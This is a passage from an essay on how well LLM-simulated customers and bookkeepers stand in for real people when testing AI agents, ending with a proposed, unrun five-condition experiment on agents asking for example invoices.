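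Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that people and simulated customers used a similar number of words per message, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. Both results can be true, because a few long messages can raise an average that includes many short ones. The short messages matter more for an agent that asks for examples, because a message like "Review" leaves out details such as the purchase order number.

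Simulators may also reveal more than their designers intended. Pranav M R and colleagues told theirs to reveal one detail at a time, but 31 per cent of its answers to one trained assistant and 20 per cent of its answers to another contained at least two hidden details. Nearly all the details were on the topic of the question, so the assistants weren't simply tricking the simulator, but a busy bookkeeper would probably say less.

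A simulator also has knowledge that the person lacks. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies to a chatbot with simulators' replies at the same point in the conversation. Real users objected after 20.5 per cent of chatbot replies that challenged their view and 8.2 per cent of those that endorsed it. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna objected after 27.1 per cent of both. Its objections depended mainly on whether the chatbot was correct. When the chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken claim, the simulator objected 58.1 per cent of the time, in effect correcting the user it was simulating.

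Telling the simulator to use only what the user had shown reduced this fact-checking but didn't stop it. Two Claude simulators came closer to people in how much a challenge changed their behaviour, though they objected far more often overall. Language models labelled the replies and judged which claims were correct, so the exact figures are uncertain. This is still a risk for the invoice test, because a simulated bookkeeper who has read the hidden rule can state it perfectly and spot any error in the agent's version, which a real bookkeeper may be unable to do.

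Simulators can be more or less patient than people. On a maths task in *KnowSim* (2026), people took 8.6 turns on average, while basic simulated users stopped after 3.1 because they quickly declared themselves satisfied. A simulator like that would approve the agent's rule without checking it. But simulators also tend to put up with mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that they used less accusatory language than real customers and more often just tried another approach.

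Developers can instruct a simulator to be difficult. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has simulated users who are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves or refuse to answer. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), agents apologised much more to impatient users, and the agents that apologised most tended to be those whose performance dropped the most. These are useful stress tests, but they don't show how often a real bookkeeper is vague or impatient.

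Testing an agent with simulated customers instead of people affects its score. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable. The choice of simulator also matters. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, changing only the model that simulated the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

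Simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how well an agent does with real people. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time. Some of this is expected, because the researchers chose the tasks by those five results, and an agent that had an unlucky run would probably do better on a second attempt. But the simulators were also less accurate for some groups than for others. The average gap between simulated and real success was 20.3 points for speakers of African American English and 11.7 for speakers of standard American English.

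Simulation can also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24.5 per cent of those with people. When the customer was a person, the customer had usually misunderstood or left something out. A well-worded request should prevent such failures, but a developer who tests with simulated customers would miss many of them.

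Some simulated users pass for people. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46 per cent of the time, close to chance. But a simulator that sounds like a person may not respond to different requests as a person would, and a test of how well an agent asks depends on those differences in response.

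Simulators do no better when they rate the agent afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service agent as more human-like and more worth using again than people did. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

### A full test with the invoices

The following test is the writer's own, and nobody has run it. It is meant to show whether the agent learns more from examples it chooses than from examples it gets by other means.

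Every agent starts with the recording of the 1,400-euro invoice, which again has no purchase order number. There are five conditions:

| Condition | What the participant receives |
|---|---|
| No request | Nothing. The agent works from the recording alone. |
| Open request | "Please file three more invoices so that I can learn how you do it." The participant picks them from a pile of forty. |
| Random invoices | "Please file these three invoices as you normally would", with three from the pile chosen at random |
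| Targeted invoices | The same words, with three invoices that the agent chose to separate its rules |
| Targeted invoices with a reason | The same three invoices, plus what the agent is unsure of and an invitation to say if the reason was something else |

#### The rules and the people

Six hidden rules all fit the recording. An invoice goes to Review if it is foreign, if it is over 1,000, if the supplier is new, if it is both foreign and over 1,000, if it has any of those three warning signs, or if it has no purchase order number. The agent isn't told about the purchase order rule. If it sends the three invoices from the strong request shown earlier, it may still need the participant's comment to tell that rule from the one requiring an invoice to be both foreign and over 1,000.

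The participants are people who handle invoices at work. They learn the rule by filing practice invoices and being told whether each was right, until they get 18 out of 20. They aren't given the rule in writing because they could copy it out for the agent, which would make the test too easy. Practice is a poor substitute for years in the job, but it means they know the rule mainly from using it. They then start another paid task, such as data entry. The agent messages them while they are busy with it, and they are free to ignore the message.

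Each person takes part in one condition with one rule, so nobody gets better at teaching between conditions. The first condition needs no people. The four conditions that involve a request need 72 people each, or 12 per rule, for a total of 288.

#### What to measure

After the reply, the agent files 48 new invoices without help. They cover every combination of the three warning signs, with and without a purchase order number, three times each. An agent with the right rule files all 48 correctly, while one that files by currency when the amount is what matters gets 24 right. The researchers can also weight the results by how common each combination is in a real office, to estimate how many mistakes the firm would notice.

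The main measure is the share of these invoices that the agent files correctly. If someone ignores the request, the agent files by its best guess and the result still counts. The researchers also record how long each person spent on the request, whether they answered, and whether they filed the examples correctly. This last check shows whether a poor result came from a bad request or from a participant who had forgotten the rule.

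Testing for unnecessary requests requires a second round, in which the agent decides whether to ask. In half of the tasks, last year's files contain enough information to determine the rule, so the agent has no need to ask. This round needs no participants, because the researchers only have to check whether the agent sends a message or starts filing.

#### What would count as failure

If half the agents got all 48 invoices right and half got 24 right, the scores would have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 72 people in each condition, the test would have about a four in five chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points. A nonsignificant result would not show that targeted requests are useless, so the researchers should decide beforehand how large a gain would be worth having. Ten points, or about five invoices, seems reasonable.

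Targeted requests with a reason would have failed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for their advantage over open requests lay entirely below ten points. The interval would extend about eight points either side of the measured advantage, so a measured advantage of one point or less would meet this condition.

The other conditions help explain a success. If targeted invoices beat the open request but do no better than random ones, attaching invoices helped people, but the agent's careful choice of invoices added nothing. If giving the reason makes no difference, the agent can leave it out so the bookkeeper has less to read.

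A targeted request could also produce better results only because people spent longer on it. To test this, the researchers should add a group that gets an open request and files as many invoices as it can in the time the targeted group took. If this group's agents do as well, the targeted request has no advantage for the bookkeeper.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers could run the whole test with simulated bookkeepers to find confusing messages and faults in the scoring. They should keep those results and compare them with the human results in each condition. A simulator that scores ten points too high in every condition could still be used to compare requests, but one that answers the open request with three perfectly chosen invoices would hide the difference the test is meant to measure.
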